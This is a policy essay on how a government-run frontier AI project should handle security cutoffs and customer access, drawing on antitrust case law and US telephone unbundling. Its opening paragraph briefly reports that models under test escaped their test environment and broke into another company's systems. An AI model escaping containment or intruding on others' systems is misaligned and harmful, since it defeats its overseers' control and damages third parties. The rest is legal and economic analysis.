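There is a reasonable case for letting a government act quickly. A developer loses money when it withdraws a model, so it may play down a danger, and officials may have intelligence that they can't publish. Developers also make mistakes. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey describe how, in July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. If a model gives attackers a new ability, waiting two weeks to restrict it could do more damage than losing access to it for that long.

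The evidence that Fable 5 did so is weak. Anthropic found that every other model it tried, including some much weaker ones, could produce the most serious result in the Amazon report. Anthropic had an interest in finding this, but it named the models, so the government could check. If Anthropic was right, the order took a product away from its customers while the same ability remained available in other models. The order was also very broad. One of its legal grounds concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet the order applied to a Canadian writing legal software.

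Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5 even though it has fewer safeguards, probably because Commerce could approve Mythos 5's users individually. Individual approval makes sense for security, but it means large, well-known institutions get access first and companies like Legion get it last.

The government warned no one outside it before sending Anthropic the letter, which arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the danger. Four members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick 12 questions about this in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), including whether Commerce had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, whether it had tested other companies' models by the same standard, and who would decide when to restore access.

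Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, answered some of this at a hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that a letter of this kind does not need the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which a licence can require. Skipping that step is defensible on the first day of an emergency, but much harder to defend two weeks later, when there has been plenty of time to consult them.

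Anthropic didn't dispute that governments should be able to block dangerous models, but it wanted them to do so under a law with a clear, fair process based on technical facts. RUSI contrasts the American scheme for previewing models, which uses a classified threshold, with the European Union's AI Act, which gives officials published powers to demand information about a model and evaluate it.

### Writing a security exception

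The joint project would need a right to cut customers off for security reasons, and Larkfield would need limits on that right. The access terms should first list the dangers that justify a cutoff, such as serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and require evidence that the model adds to what people can already do. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a scale that scores a failed safeguard by how much it adds to what people can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could discover it.

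A monopoly would make the first of these tests easier to meet. Anthropic could defend Fable 5 by pointing to GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, but the project's best model might be far ahead of any other, so a failure in its safeguards would more often give people a new ability. That would sometimes justify a restriction, so the terms should require the project to block only the dangerous use unless it can't do so without withdrawing the whole model. A filter on cyberattacks would leave nearly all of Larkfield's work unaffected, though it might interfere with cyber insurance claims, where an adjuster has to understand how a hacker got in.

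Restrictions on particular users should depend on something the project can check. Anthropic could not enforce a rule based on nationality, but it could enforce Lutnick's second letter, which named institutions and cleared their foreign employees too.

In an emergency, one official should be able to restrict access within hours, and the project's head of security could have that power. Lutnick's June letter had no end date, but this restriction should lapse after 14 days unless a technical panel confirms the danger and a body with no role in sales votes to extend it. No single government should be able to carry that vote alone, as the United States could under MacAskill's draft treaty if a simple majority were enough. The 14-day limit is somewhat arbitrary, but it is roughly how long a hurried review takes. Commerce took 14 days to clear the first institutions and 18 to lift the controls.

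Customers can't expect notice in a real emergency, but they should get written reasons within a day or two, detailed enough to show which uses the restriction affects and what would end it. For less urgent changes, such as a stricter filter, a month's notice would let Larkfield test its software first. A product that worked with Fable 5 on 11 June might have failed on 1 July because of the new filter, even though the model had the same name.

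Larkfield should be able to appeal on its own behalf. Anthropic negotiated an end to the June order, but Legion's only formal remedy was to sue. A joint project would have even less reason than Anthropic to fight a restriction, since its owners would be the governments imposing it. An outside panel cleared to see secret evidence should rule within a week and be able to narrow or end the restriction. If the panel finds that the project had no good grounds, the project should refund customers for service they paid for but didn't get.

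Equal treatment is the hardest term to write, because safety researchers need the unrestricted model and a blanket rule would stop their work. The terms could exempt testing and research on safeguards but apply every limit to finished products, including those that the project or its contractor sells. If a product from the project or its contractor qualifies for fuller access because its users see only a narrow kind of output, Larkfield's product should qualify on the same conditions. The project should publish those conditions before it launches its own product, so that outside companies have time to meet them. It should also tell customers about every limit, but share details that would help people evade a limit only with an auditor.

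Safety checks should not become a way to collect competitors' data. Anthropic stores Fable 5's requests and answers for up to 30 days, or up to two years if it suspects a violation. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Microsoft restricted internal use of the model because of this policy. A joint project would probably insist on similar data retention, which Larkfield could accept if only the staff who investigate misuse could read the records.

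Finally, the project should keep an older model running, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8. A restriction on the new model should not extend to the old one unless the panel finds the old one dangerous too. The project would need enough capacity to move everyone over at once, but the chips from the suspended model could supply much of it. Larkfield would also have to keep the adapter it had tuned for the old model and test its software with it every few months.

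## When competition law makes a monopolist deal

The access terms that Larkfield needs will help it only if the project agrees to them. If the project refuses to sell to Larkfield at all, Larkfield could ask a court to order it to. Companies are usually free to refuse to deal with competitors, but the essential-facilities doctrine makes a monopolist share something that its competitors need and can't reasonably build for themselves, such as the only bridges into a city. American courts have nearly abandoned the doctrine, while European courts apply a strict test to which they have made several exceptions. A ban on training rival models would give Larkfield a stronger case than most, though Larkfield might have trouble suing a group of governments.

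### The only way into St. Louis

The doctrine began with railways. In the early twentieth century, 24 lines met at St. Louis, but none ran through it because the Mississippi was in the way. Trains could cross the river on two toll bridges or a ferry company's boats. These three systems were separate until the Terminal Railroad Association, which six railways had set up in 1889, acquired them all. The association had 14 owners by the time the government sued.

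The bridges were open to any railway that paid the toll, but the association also owned the tracks leading to them. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis* (1912) accepts that outside railways could apparently cross at the same charges as the owners, but they had no right to do so. A newcomer could become an owner only if every existing owner agreed. When the Rock Island railway tried to buy the ferry company to get its own route into St. Louis, the owners bid against it, then settled by letting it become an owner.

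The Court accepted a single system, because a city doesn't need a separate bridge for every railway. It objected that only some of the railways that had to use the system controlled it. The association could keep the crossings if it became the "impartial agent" of all of those railways. It had to let any railway become an equal co-owner on reasonable terms, and offer railways that didn't join access on terms as close as possible to the owners'. If the parties couldn't agree on a plan, the three systems would have to separate again.

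A joint project would also combine developers that used to compete, and only some of the countries that depended on it would control it. Larkfield would benefit from the St. Louis remedy, especially its terms for customers who own no share. But the association had gained its power by buying up the alternatives, and courts are more reluctant to interfere when a monopolist has built the facility itself.

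### From telephone wires to ski passes

American courts first used the name "essential facility" in a 1977 case about a football stadium (Guggenberger 2021, *The Essential Facilities Doctrine in the Digital Economy*). The usual test comes from a dispute between MCI, a new long-distance telephone company, and AT&T. MCI had its own microwave towers between Chicago and St. Louis but needed AT&T's local wires to reach its customers' offices.

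*MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co.* (Cudahy, 1983), an appeal court opinion, describes AT&T's efforts to avoid supplying all the connections MCI wanted. In December 1973, a court ordered AT&T to provide them. A higher court reversed that order on 15 April 1974, and the next day AT&T told its local companies to disconnect MCI's customers on 24 hours' notice. A week later, the federal telephone regulator ordered the connections restored. A jury eventually awarded MCI $600 million, which the law automatically tripled. The appeal court upheld part of the verdict but ordered a new trial on the amount of damages.

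The court set out four conditions for a claim. A monopolist must control the facility, a competitor must be unable to duplicate it practically or reasonably, the monopolist must have denied the competitor its use, and sharing it must be feasible. The claim over AT&T's local network met all four. Building a second network would have been prohibitively expensive, and the court said regulators would not have approved one. The same court later allowed monopolists to raise any legitimate business reason for refusing access under the feasibility condition.

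The Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Aspen Skiing* (1985) without relying on the doctrine. One company ran three of the four ski areas at Aspen, Colorado, and a smaller competitor, Highlands, ran the fourth. They had sold a joint pass for years, until they disagreed about how to share the revenue. The larger company then withdrew from the pass and refused to sell Highlands its lift tickets, even at full retail price. Highlands could not easily expand because, the Court noted, developing most of the suitable land required approval from the Forest Service and from a county that was limiting growth. The Court upheld the verdict for Highlands because the evidence suggested that the larger company had given up sales and goodwill to weaken a competitor.

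*Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) made such cases very hard to win. Federal law required Verizon to share its local telephone network, and a law firm that bought its service from a competitor claimed that Verizon was deliberately serving competitors badly. The Supreme Court dismissed the claim. It distinguished the Aspen case because Verizon had never chosen to deal with its competitors and didn't voluntarily sell network access to anyone else (Hovenkamp 2022, *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech*). The Court also held that antitrust law, as Americans call competition law, should not add a duty to deal where regulation already imposes one, even though the telephone statute expressly preserved antitrust law. The Court said it had never recognised the essential-facilities doctrine and didn't need to accept or reject it in this case.

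Most appeal courts now expect a plaintiff to show that the monopolist ended a voluntary arrangement and gave up short-term profit by doing so. Novell, which owned the word processor WordPerfect, lost such a case against Microsoft over access to Windows 95 APIs. The judge, Neil Gorsuch, who is now on the Supreme Court, accepted that a refusal can shut out a competitor without costing the monopolist anything, but he preferred to err on the side of leaving companies free to choose whether to deal with competitors.

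### Europe's strict test and its exceptions

EU law forbids a company from abusing a dominant position. In *Bronner* (1998), the publisher of Der Standard, a small Austrian newspaper, wanted to pay Mediaprint, a much larger publisher, to deliver the paper to subscribers' homes. Mediaprint, which ran the only nationwide home-delivery service for newspapers in Austria, refused.

The EU Court of Justice told the Austrian court that a refusal like this is an abuse only if it is likely to eliminate all competition from the company that asked, has no objective justification, and concerns a service that is indispensable to that company's business. Der Standard could reach readers by post and through shops and kiosks, even if these were less convenient. The newspaper also had to show that technical, legal or economic obstacles made a second delivery service impossible or unreasonably difficult. To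 show that the obstacle was economic, it had to prove that even a newspaper group as large as Mediaprint could not run a second service at a profit, not just that it was too small to afford one itself.

Later judgments explain that this test protects a company's freedom of contract and its incentive to invest, and do not apply the test where those reasons are weak. Slovak Telekom, the former telephone monopoly, had a regulatory duty to rent its local lines to competitors, but offered them on unfair terms. In 2021 the Court held that the European Commission did not have to prove that the lines were indispensable, because the law already required Slovak Telekom to share them. *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets* (Zapata Sevilla, 2024) concludes that a legal duty to give access makes it easier to find an abuse.

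In the *Lithuanian Railways* case, decided in 2023, the state-owned company had torn up 19 kilometres of track towards Latvia when a large customer, an oil refinery, was considering moving its freight to the Latvian railway. The Court treated destroying a track as different from refusing to share it, because destruction leaves the track unusable for everyone, including its operator. It also noted that public money had paid for the track and that Lithuanian Railways did not own it. The company therefore had no investment of its own for the *Bronner* test to protect.

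In the *Android Auto* case (2025), the energy company Enel wanted its app for finding and booking electric-car chargers to work with Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, and Italy's competition authority fined it €102 million. The app still worked on a phone, so access was not indispensable. But the Court required indispensability only for facilities that a company has built solely for its own business. Google had opened Android Auto to outside developers, so it was enough that access would make Enel's app more attractive. Google could still refuse if the connection would endanger the platform's security or was technically impossible. Otherwise it had to enable the connection within a reasonable time, and could charge an appropriate fee.

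### Larkfield goes to court

Suppose the project sells its own claims software and gives several companies API access, but refuses Larkfield. In an American court, Larkfield would have to satisfy the four MCI conditions and the stricter requirements that followed *Trinko*.

The treaty would make the project the only legal source of frontier models, but that alone would not prove a monopoly, because the court would first decide which market matters. If insurers are happy with software that runs on a smaller, permitted model, the project has plenty of competition and Larkfield's claim fails. Larkfield would need evidence that insurers insist on frontier quality, such as customers who left after it lost access.

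The training ban would make the most difference to duplication. Today, a court could say that Larkfield could build its own frontier model, as several companies have, with enough money or the right partners. Under the treaty, that would be illegal however much money Larkfield raised. The courts in the MCI and Aspen cases both counted the need for official approval among the obstacles to building an alternative. But a ban with exceptions is weaker evidence, because a judge would probably expect Larkfield to have applied for one and been refused. MacAskill's draft has such exceptions, since it lets developers apply for permission to train above the limit.

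Larkfield can easily prove denial if the project refuses it access. If the project supplied Larkfield badly, Larkfield would be in much the same position as Verizon's competitors. Access should be technically feasible, because the project already provides it to others. However, Hovenkamp notes that sharing must not interfere with the owner's own use. He gives the example of a factory that runs day and night, where making room for a competitor would only move production from one company to another. A project with no spare chips could make the same argument about Larkfield's requests, and it could also cite security concerns.

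American law also requires the company asking for access to be an actual or potential competitor of the monopolist. If the project sold only access, Larkfield would be an ordinary customer and would have no claim of this kind. Most courts would also require Larkfield to show that the project had once served it voluntarily. The project would therefore be legally safer if it never accepted Larkfield than if it served Larkfield for two years and then stopped, which gives it a reason to be careful about taking on customers.

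Larkfield would have a better chance in Europe. If *Bronner* applied, the training ban would be the kind of legal obstacle the Court had in mind. But Der Standard could also be distributed by post and through kiosks, and a smaller permitted model might give Larkfield a similar alternative. Even if the ban proved that Larkfield couldn't copy the project's model, Larkfield would still have to show that it couldn't stay in business without access to that model.

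Larkfield would therefore prefer to argue that *Bronner* doesn't apply, and its best support is *Android Auto*. A project that sells API access has built something for outsiders to use, so Larkfield might only have to show that the model makes its software more attractive. But the ruling may not cover Larkfield's case, because Enel had a finished app that needed a connection to a screen, while Larkfield would rely on the project's model for much of the work its software did. And if the project opened no API to anyone, as might happen under the MAGIC proposal, Larkfield couldn't make this argument.

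An access duty in the treaty would help Larkfield's competition claim in Europe but probably hurt it in the United States. Under *Slovak Telekom*, Larkfield would no longer have to prove that access was indispensable. An American court following *Trinko* would probably leave Larkfield to seek a remedy from whichever regulator enforced the treaty, even if that regulator was slow.

### How readily should courts order access?

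Zapata Sevilla wants courts to order access to AI models only rarely. He adopts the legal scholar Nicolas Petit's view that large technology companies keep monopolies in their main markets but compete hard for new ones, including AI. Making these companies share their models would reduce what they earn from good models and so weaken their incentive to improve them. He also opposes writing access duties into regulation. Telecoms regulation was supposed to shrink as competition grew, he argues, but was still expanding after more than 20 years.

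He accepts that requiring indispensability may be too strict in digital markets, where no legal or physical limit prevents others from creating alternatives. He would relax that requirement and look instead at the monopolist's reasons for refusing to deal. His proposed test is still narrow, because a refusal would be illegal only if objective evidence, such as profits given up to hurt a competitor, left no explanation except a wish to shut out competition.

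A joint project would undermine the case for this test, because the law would prevent others from creating alternatives and the project would have no rival developers to beat. Larkfield would also find the test almost impossible to pass, since a project founded for safety reasons could nearly always offer safety as another explanation. Zapata Sevilla himself expects disputes over access if one closed model becomes the standard and other companies can't compete without it.

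Guggenberger wants to revive the essential-facilities doctrine, mainly to deal with online platforms. He blames its decline partly on Chicago School scholars, who he thinks cared about rewarding innovation but neglected competition in adjacent and future markets. He notes that the Supreme Court ordered access in the St. Louis case as an alternative to a break-up. That alternative is worth considering here because splitting up a joint project would restart the race between developers that governments had created the project to stop, whereas making it sell access would leave its monopoly on training intact.

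Hovenkamp's position falls between these two. He thinks American courts have confused two kinds of refusal. Suppose a company owns the only satellites that bring fast internet to rural areas. If it won't let another internet provider use them, it is protecting the monopoly it built, and he would usually allow that. If it blocks other companies' internet telephone services so that customers have to use its own, it is extending its monopoly into a second market. He would judge that refusal as courts judge tying, in which a monopolist makes customers who want one of its products take another as well.

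He also shows why a monopolist would often refuse to deal with a competitor at any price. The table below uses the numbers from his example, with the project and Larkfield as the two sellers. Their products are identical, and each unit costs €1 for the model and €1 for everything else. The price starts at €14 and falls by €1 for every unit sold.

| What the project does | Units sold by the project | Units sold by Larkfield | Retail price | Project's profit | Larkfield's profit |
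|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses access | 6 | 0 | €8 | €36 | €0 |
| Sells access for €4 | 5 | 2 | €7 | €31 | €4 |
| Sells access at its cost of €1 | 4 | 4 | €6 | €16 | €16 |

At an access price of €4, the project earns €5 less than it would by refusing, and Larkfield makes only €4, so Larkfield couldn't compensate the project even by handing over its whole profit. The same is true of any access price low enough for Larkfield to make sales. Insurers do better when both companies sell, because they get more software at a lower price. This could change if Larkfield had a better product or reached insurers that the project couldn't, since total profit might then rise.

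Hovenkamp concludes that refusals like this routinely serve to exclude competitors, even though courts insist that a duty to deal should be rare. Courts avoid this contradiction by requiring proof of facts such as an earlier arrangement. This requirement protects investment but also defeats claims that deserve to succeed.

Larkfield's claim would probably be of the second kind, about extending a monopoly. Hovenkamp asks whether the two products are distinct, whether anyone besides the competing sellers wants the first one, and whether the competitor developed its own product independently. A general model is not a substitute for claims software, at least until it can do the whole job unaided, and hospitals and banks would want the project's model too. The answer to the last question depends on how much Larkfield has built. It developed its own links to insurers' systems and tested procedures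 for handling claims. A company that only put its name on the model's answers would be asking to resell the project's product.

Larkfield would still have to show that the refusal closed off a substantial part of the market. If 40% of insurers needed software that ran on a frontier model, and the project did not supply any competing seller, the refusal would have closed off 40% of the market. Hovenkamp thinks closing off 36% could well be enough in a tying case.

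### When taxpayers fund the monopoly

The main objection to forced sharing is that nobody will build an expensive facility if competitors can use it as soon as it is finished. This objection is good when a private company has risked its own money. Hovenkamp replies that in his second kind of refusal, the owner keeps its original monopoly and the profits from it.

The objection is even weaker for a project that governments pay for, because they would be funding it largely for safety and security. Hovenkamp's case for leaving monopolists alone assumes that they earned their position by doing something better than others, but a treaty would protect this project from competition whether its models were good or bad. The treaty would also forbid competitors from building their own facilities, so forced sharing could not discourage them from doing so. In Europe, Larkfield could cite *Lithuanian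 Railways*, although its argument would be stronger if the Court had relied on public funding alone.

Some of the objection would still apply, because few of the proposals rely entirely on taxpayers. MacAskill's draft lets companies buy shares in the profits, and CFG's European laboratory would need income from licences. Investors might stay away if they expected courts to force down the price of access. But a duty to sell at a reasonable price would still bring in revenue. Larkfield also needs an incentive to invest, and it has little reason to spend years developing claims software if the project can cut it off once the software succeeds.

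### Courts and the price of access

An order to deal is little use without a price, and courts dislike setting prices. The St. Louis judgment left railway charges to the federal railway regulator. When the case came back in 1924, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that setting rates was a job for legislators, not judges, and that the decree did not regulate rates.

Hovenkamp thinks that when a monopolist already sells to others, courts can usually avoid setting terms themselves by ordering it to offer the competitor the same terms. If the project charges other application businesses €50 for the access Larkfield wants, the court can order it to charge Larkfield €50. If the project has no outside customers, the court would have to invent a price, service levels and technical conditions, which Hovenkamp says a cautious court could reasonably decline to do.

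Terms that are the same for every customer can still be expensive. In the United States, a company that gained its monopoly lawfully may charge any price unless a regulator limits it. EU law forbids unfair prices, but the authorities seldom bring such cases because a fair price is hard to determine. Separate case law covers margin squeezes.

Courts are also slow. The appeals court ruled almost nine years after AT&T disconnected MCI's customers. Enel asked Google for access to Android Auto in 2018, and the Court of Justice ruled in 2025. Larkfield would need a temporary order in the meantime, and a judge can more easily order a supplier to continue existing service than to start serving a new customer.

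### Suing a group of governments

All this assumes that competition law applies to the project. EU competition law covers "undertakings", meaning any entity engaged in economic activity, whatever its legal form or funding. A body run by governments can therefore be an undertaking when it sells things, but not when it exercises public authority.

The EU's highest court has twice considered Eurocontrol, an intergovernmental organisation for air-traffic safety. In the first case, decided in 1994, the German airline SAT refused to pay its charges for using European airspace and accused Eurocontrol of abusing a dominant position. The Court held that Eurocontrol was not an undertaking, because controlling airspace is typically a job for public authorities. It noted that Eurocontrol had to serve every aircraft in the airspace it controlled, even if the owner hadn't paid.

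In the second case, Selex, an Italian maker of air-traffic systems, complained about how Eurocontrol developed technical standards, handled intellectual property in prototypes, and advised governments on buying equipment. A lower court thought the advice was an economic activity, since private consultants could have provided it. In 2009 the Court of Justice disagreed. Eurocontrol gave the advice in pursuit of air safety, and the Court would not separate it from the organisation's public work.

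A joint project would look more commercial than Eurocontrol, because it would sell access by the token and presumably stop serving customers who didn't pay. Competition law should therefore apply to its prices and to any favouritism towards its own claims software. It probably wouldn't cover decisions about who may train a large model, because those are much closer to controlling airspace. Decisions about who may use a model are harder to classify. The project would say that they belong to its safety work, and the Selex judgment would give it some support. Larkfield might therefore be able to challenge a high price but not a refusal of access.

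The contractor would be easier to sue, because a private company selling software is plainly an undertaking. But EU law doesn't hold companies responsible for conduct that legislation forces on them. If the treaty required the contractor to turn Larkfield away, Larkfield's complaint would be against the governments that wrote the treaty.

American law has similar gaps. In 2004 the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law did not apply to the Postal Service because it was part of the federal government. An international organisation is not part of that government, and since a 2019 Supreme Court ruling its commercial activities are no longer automatically immune from lawsuits in the United States. Its founding treaty can still grant it wider immunity. Even a private participant may have some protection. Comsat, the American company that took part in the satellite organisation Intelsat, had some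 for its work there.

Governments could settle most of this when they write the treaty. They could classify the sale of access as a commercial activity, apply competition law to it, and waive immunity in disputes about it. Refusals on safety grounds could go to the independent appeal panel that Larkfield needs anyway.

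## Unbundling the US telephone network, 1996 to 2005

In 1996 Congress tried to open local telephone monopolies to competition without relying on lawsuits like MCI's. It required the monopolies to rent out their networks and told regulators to decide which parts and at what price. Hundreds of companies entered the market. At their peak they served almost a fifth of the country's telephone lines, but about half of those lines ran entirely on networks rented from the companies they were competing with. When regulators ended that arrangement in 2005, the two largest entrants were already selling themselves to former monopolists.

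### Three ways in

A local telephone network has loops (the wires from homes and offices to the switches), switches that direct calls, and trunks that carry calls between switches. The 1984 break-up of AT&T left the regional companies that owned these networks with local monopolies. The Supreme Court's *AT&T Corp. v. Iowa Utilities Board* (1999) explains that people had long thought local service was a natural monopoly, which one company can supply more cheaply than two, so states usually gave a single company the exclusive right to serve each area.

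The Telecommunications Act of 1996 ended those exclusive rights. Senator John Breaux said incumbents would have to let competitors in to "try to beat your economic brains out", in a speech quoted in the Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. FCC* (2002). The Act gave entrants three ways into the market. An entrant could build its own network and connect it to the incumbent's, so that its customers could call everyone else. It could buy the incumbent's finished service at a wholesale price and resell it. Or it could rent parts of the incumbent's network separately, which is called unbundling.

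Larkfield would like several of the Act's other terms. An incumbent had to give entrants connections at least as good as those it gave its own services. It also had to give public notice of technical changes that would affect entrants. If the companies couldn't agree on terms, either could ask the state's utility commission to arbitrate. An entrant could also claim individual terms from agreements the incumbent had made with others.

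Congress left the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to decide which parts incumbents had to rent out. The FCC had to consider whether access to proprietary parts was "necessary" and whether going without other parts would "impair" an entrant's ability to offer its service, but the Act did not define either word.

Under the FCC's first list, issued in August 1996, an entrant could rent everything it needed to run a telephone company. The list had seven items: loops, the devices connecting loops to customers' wiring, switching, transmission between exchanges, signalling networks and databases, the systems for ordering and billing, and operator and directory services.

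### A line or the whole service

An entrant that rented only the loop needed its own switch. It usually had to install equipment in the incumbent's building and have a technician move each customer's wire to that equipment. This transfer, known as a hot cut, was slow and expensive, and a mistake could leave the customer without phone service.

An entrant could avoid all this by renting the loop, switching and transport already connected, a combination called the unbundled network element platform, or UNE-P. The incumbent could usually move a customer to the entrant just by changing its records. The entrant set its own prices and handled billing, but it could offer only what the incumbent's equipment supported. It was in much the same position as a company that puts its own name on a supplier's API answers. Renting only the loop was closer to what Cursor did when it built on Kimi.

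The FCC also barred incumbents from disconnecting parts that were already joined, because they might do so only to make entrants pay for reconnecting them. Incumbents objected that the platform was just resale at a lower price. Resellers paid a price based on retail rates, which for business customers were well above cost because they subsidised cheap service for homes and rural areas. A company renting the platform paid only the estimated cost of the network, so it could undercut the incumbent on business service and leave it with the unprofitable home and rural customers.

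The Supreme Court upheld the rule, although the incumbents' objection had some merit. Without the rule, incumbents could have imposed needless costs even on entrants that wanted only part of the network, and Congress had ordered a phase-out of the subsidies built into retail rates.

| Way in | What the entrant provided | Basis of the price | After the 2005 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resale | Sales, billing and customer service | The retail price, less a discount | Still available |
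| The platform | Sales, billing and customer service | The estimated cost of an efficient network | No new lines, and 12 months to move existing ones |
| A rented loop | A switch and other equipment as well | The estimated cost of an efficient loop | Still available for ordinary lines, with limits on high-capacity ones |
| Its own network | Everything | Construction, plus charges for connecting to the incumbent | The right to connect continued |

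### Pricing a network nobody had built

The FCC based rents on total element long-run incremental cost (TELRIC), which is what an efficient company would spend to provide a part of the network if it were built today with the best technology available. The calculation kept the incumbent's exchanges where they were but otherwise ignored its existing network. Rent covered operating costs, depreciation, a return on capital and a share of overheads. In the Supreme Court's example, a loop that cost $100 to build would rent for $20 a year, made up of $10 in interest, $9 in depreciation and $1 in operating costs.

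State commissions set the actual rents. The incumbent and the entrants usually presented competing economic models, and the commission took some figures from each. The resulting agreements typically lasted three or four years.

Incumbents opposed TELRIC because equipment had become cheaper. They might have paid far more for a switch than it would cost to replace, but the rent would cover only the replacement cost. They argued that they had invested $342 billion in a network that TELRIC would value at only $180 billion. The Court found this comparison badly flawed. The $342 billion was before depreciation, which reduced it to $166 billion, and the $180 billion was the estimated cost of a basic network without some of the services that incumbents had to rent out.

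The FCC had good reasons not to base rents on the incumbents' books. Regulators had previously let telephone companies earn a return on their recorded investment, so the companies had an incentive to exaggerate it. Rents based on the books would also have made entrants pay for the incumbents' past mistakes.

Low rents could determine whether a company entered the market. In another of the Court's examples, an entrant rents the parts it can't duplicate for $100 and provides its own switch for $7, $3 less than renting one. If the rent on the other parts rises to $110, the entrant can no longer afford to enter and never builds its cheaper switch. By the same reasoning, cheap access to the joint project's model could leave Larkfield more money to improve its claims software.

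Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting on this issue, saw the opposite danger. He asked why an entrant would build the cheapest alternative if it could rent from the incumbent at the same cost. An entrant that did build would also risk having later rivals rent the same thing for less. He worried that incumbents would invest less too, because they would have to share the results of successful investments with rivals but bear the losses on failed ones themselves.

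The majority replied that entrants said they had invested $55 billion between 1996 and 2000, and that rents adjusted too slowly in practice for Breyer's problem to arise in full. Breyer answered that incumbents had invested over $100 billion in about the same period, and that nobody knew how much entrants would have spent under different rules. He was right that the $55 billion proved little, especially since investors were investing heavily in telecoms companies during the stock-market boom. But the incumbents had to show that TELRIC was unreasonable, not just that another method might have worked better, and the Court upheld TELRIC in May 2002.

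### Four sets of rules in nine years

The FCC had more trouble defending its list of parts. In 1996 it had decided that an entrant was impaired if doing without a part of the incumbent's network raised its costs or lowered the quality of its service at all. The Supreme Court rejected this test in January 1999, pointing out that a company whose annual profit falls from 100% of its investment to 99% can still provide its service. The FCC had also ignored whether entrants could build the part themselves or get it from someone else.

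In November 1999 the FCC tried again, asking whether the lack of a part "materially" reduced an entrant's ability to compete. It now considered other sources of supply, but its new list was almost the same as the old one. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected the new rules in May 2002, eleven days after the Supreme Court upheld TELRIC. *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2002) criticises the FCC for counting disadvantages that new companies face in every industry. One switch for 20,000 lines costs less than four switches for 5,000 lines each, for instance, but a small newcomer to almost any business has higher unit costs at first. The court wanted the FCC to focus on parts that would be wasteful to duplicate.

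The court also objected to applying nearly the same list in every market. By 1999 entrants had installed their own transmission lines in each of the 50 largest markets. In a related order, the FCC had made incumbents share the high-frequency part of the loop, which entrants used to sell broadband. The court struck down that requirement because the FCC had not considered competition from cable companies, which had 54% of high-speed lines in mid-2001. The main broadband service on telephone lines had 28%.

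In its third attempt, in August 2003, the FCC considered whether barriers would make entering a market unprofitable, counting all the revenue an entrant could expect. It decided that entrants serving homes and small businesses needed the incumbents' switches, mainly because of the cost of hot cuts. It asked state commissions to make exceptions, for example in markets with at least three competitors besides the incumbent.

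The D.C. Circuit struck down this rule as well in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004). It held that Congress had given the decision to the FCC, which could not hand it to the states, and that a national rule without the states' exceptions was too broad. State regulators asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling, but the Department of Justice opposed them and the Court declined. Seven weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled, the Supreme Court had left disputes over access largely to regulators in *Trinko*.

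The FCC ended the platform with *Unbundled Access to Network Elements*, released on 4 February 2005. It no longer required incumbents to rent out switching for homes and small businesses, because it wanted to encourage companies to build their own networks. Entrants could keep serving existing customers through the platform for 12 months at the old rent plus one dollar, but could not add new lines. By then, they had spent nearly nine years building businesses on rules that the courts repeatedly overturned.

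### What became of the entrants

In June 2001 incumbents still had 91% of the market. According to FCC figures cited by the Supreme Court, 33% of entrants used their own facilities, 23% resold service and 44% rented parts of the network. Justice Breyer noted that service over entrants' own facilities made up only 3% of the market.

Most of the later growth came from the platform, in which entrants rented the incumbents' loops and switches together. By the FCC's counts, entrants rented about 17 million lines through the platform in mid-2004, and they served about 34 million lines in total in mid-2005, roughly 19% of all lines. In Florida, which was typical, nearly all the growth in competition for residential customers at the time depended on the platform.

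Many entrants had gone bankrupt before the platform reached its peak. NorthPoint, Rhythms and Covad, which rented loops to sell broadband, all filed for bankruptcy in 2001. Verizon had agreed to merge with NorthPoint but withdrew, and NorthPoint's network soon shut down with about 100,000 lines still in use. McLeodUSA and XO, which had borrowed heavily to build networks, filed in 2002. So did WorldCom, which owned MCI and had committed one of the largest accounting frauds in American history.

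These companies failed despite low rents, but unbundling does not explain all the failures. Investors had financed far more capacity than customers wanted, and after the stock market fell in 2000, companies that needed new money every year could not get it. Some also complained that incumbents were slow to connect their customers, and a low access price was little help to a company that ran out of cash while it waited.

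AT&T and MCI, which emerged from bankruptcy in 2004, were among the largest users of the platform. AT&T was by then a long-distance company that no longer owned local networks. In July 2004, after the federal government declined to defend the platform in the Supreme Court, AT&T stopped seeking new residential customers. SBC, one of the regional companies created by the 1984 break-up, agreed in January 2005 to buy AT&T for about $16 billion and took AT&T's name. Verizon bought MCI for about $8.5 billion. Both long-distance companies had also faced falling prices and new competition from the regional companies, which had begun selling long-distance calls.

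Some smaller entrants stayed in business by signing commercial contracts with the incumbents, usually at higher prices. Others continued to rent loops, mainly to serve businesses. Cable companies, which already had their own wires into people's homes, did best among the competitors in the residential market. By the end of the decade they had more than 20 million telephone customers.

### What sharing did to investment and quality

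American investment figures can't settle the argument between Breyer and the majority, because the stock-market boom and crash affected everyone at once. European countries introduced access rules at different times and enforced them to different degrees, so they are easier to compare.

Grajek and Röller (2012), in *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries*, studied more than 70 fixed-line operators in 20 European countries over ten years, comparing their investment with an index of how strongly each country regulated access. Their model treated incumbents and entrants separately and allowed for the possibility that investment also influenced regulation. They found that stronger access regulation reduced investment by individual companies and by the industry as a whole, and that regulators granted entrants more access when incumbents invested more. An incumbent that expects this has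 less reason to improve its network.

These results support Breyer's concern, although lower investment isn't always bad for customers, since some of the missing investment might have paid for a second set of wires that nobody needed. The index also combines many rules into one number, so it can't show whether renting out a loop does the same harm as renting out a whole service.

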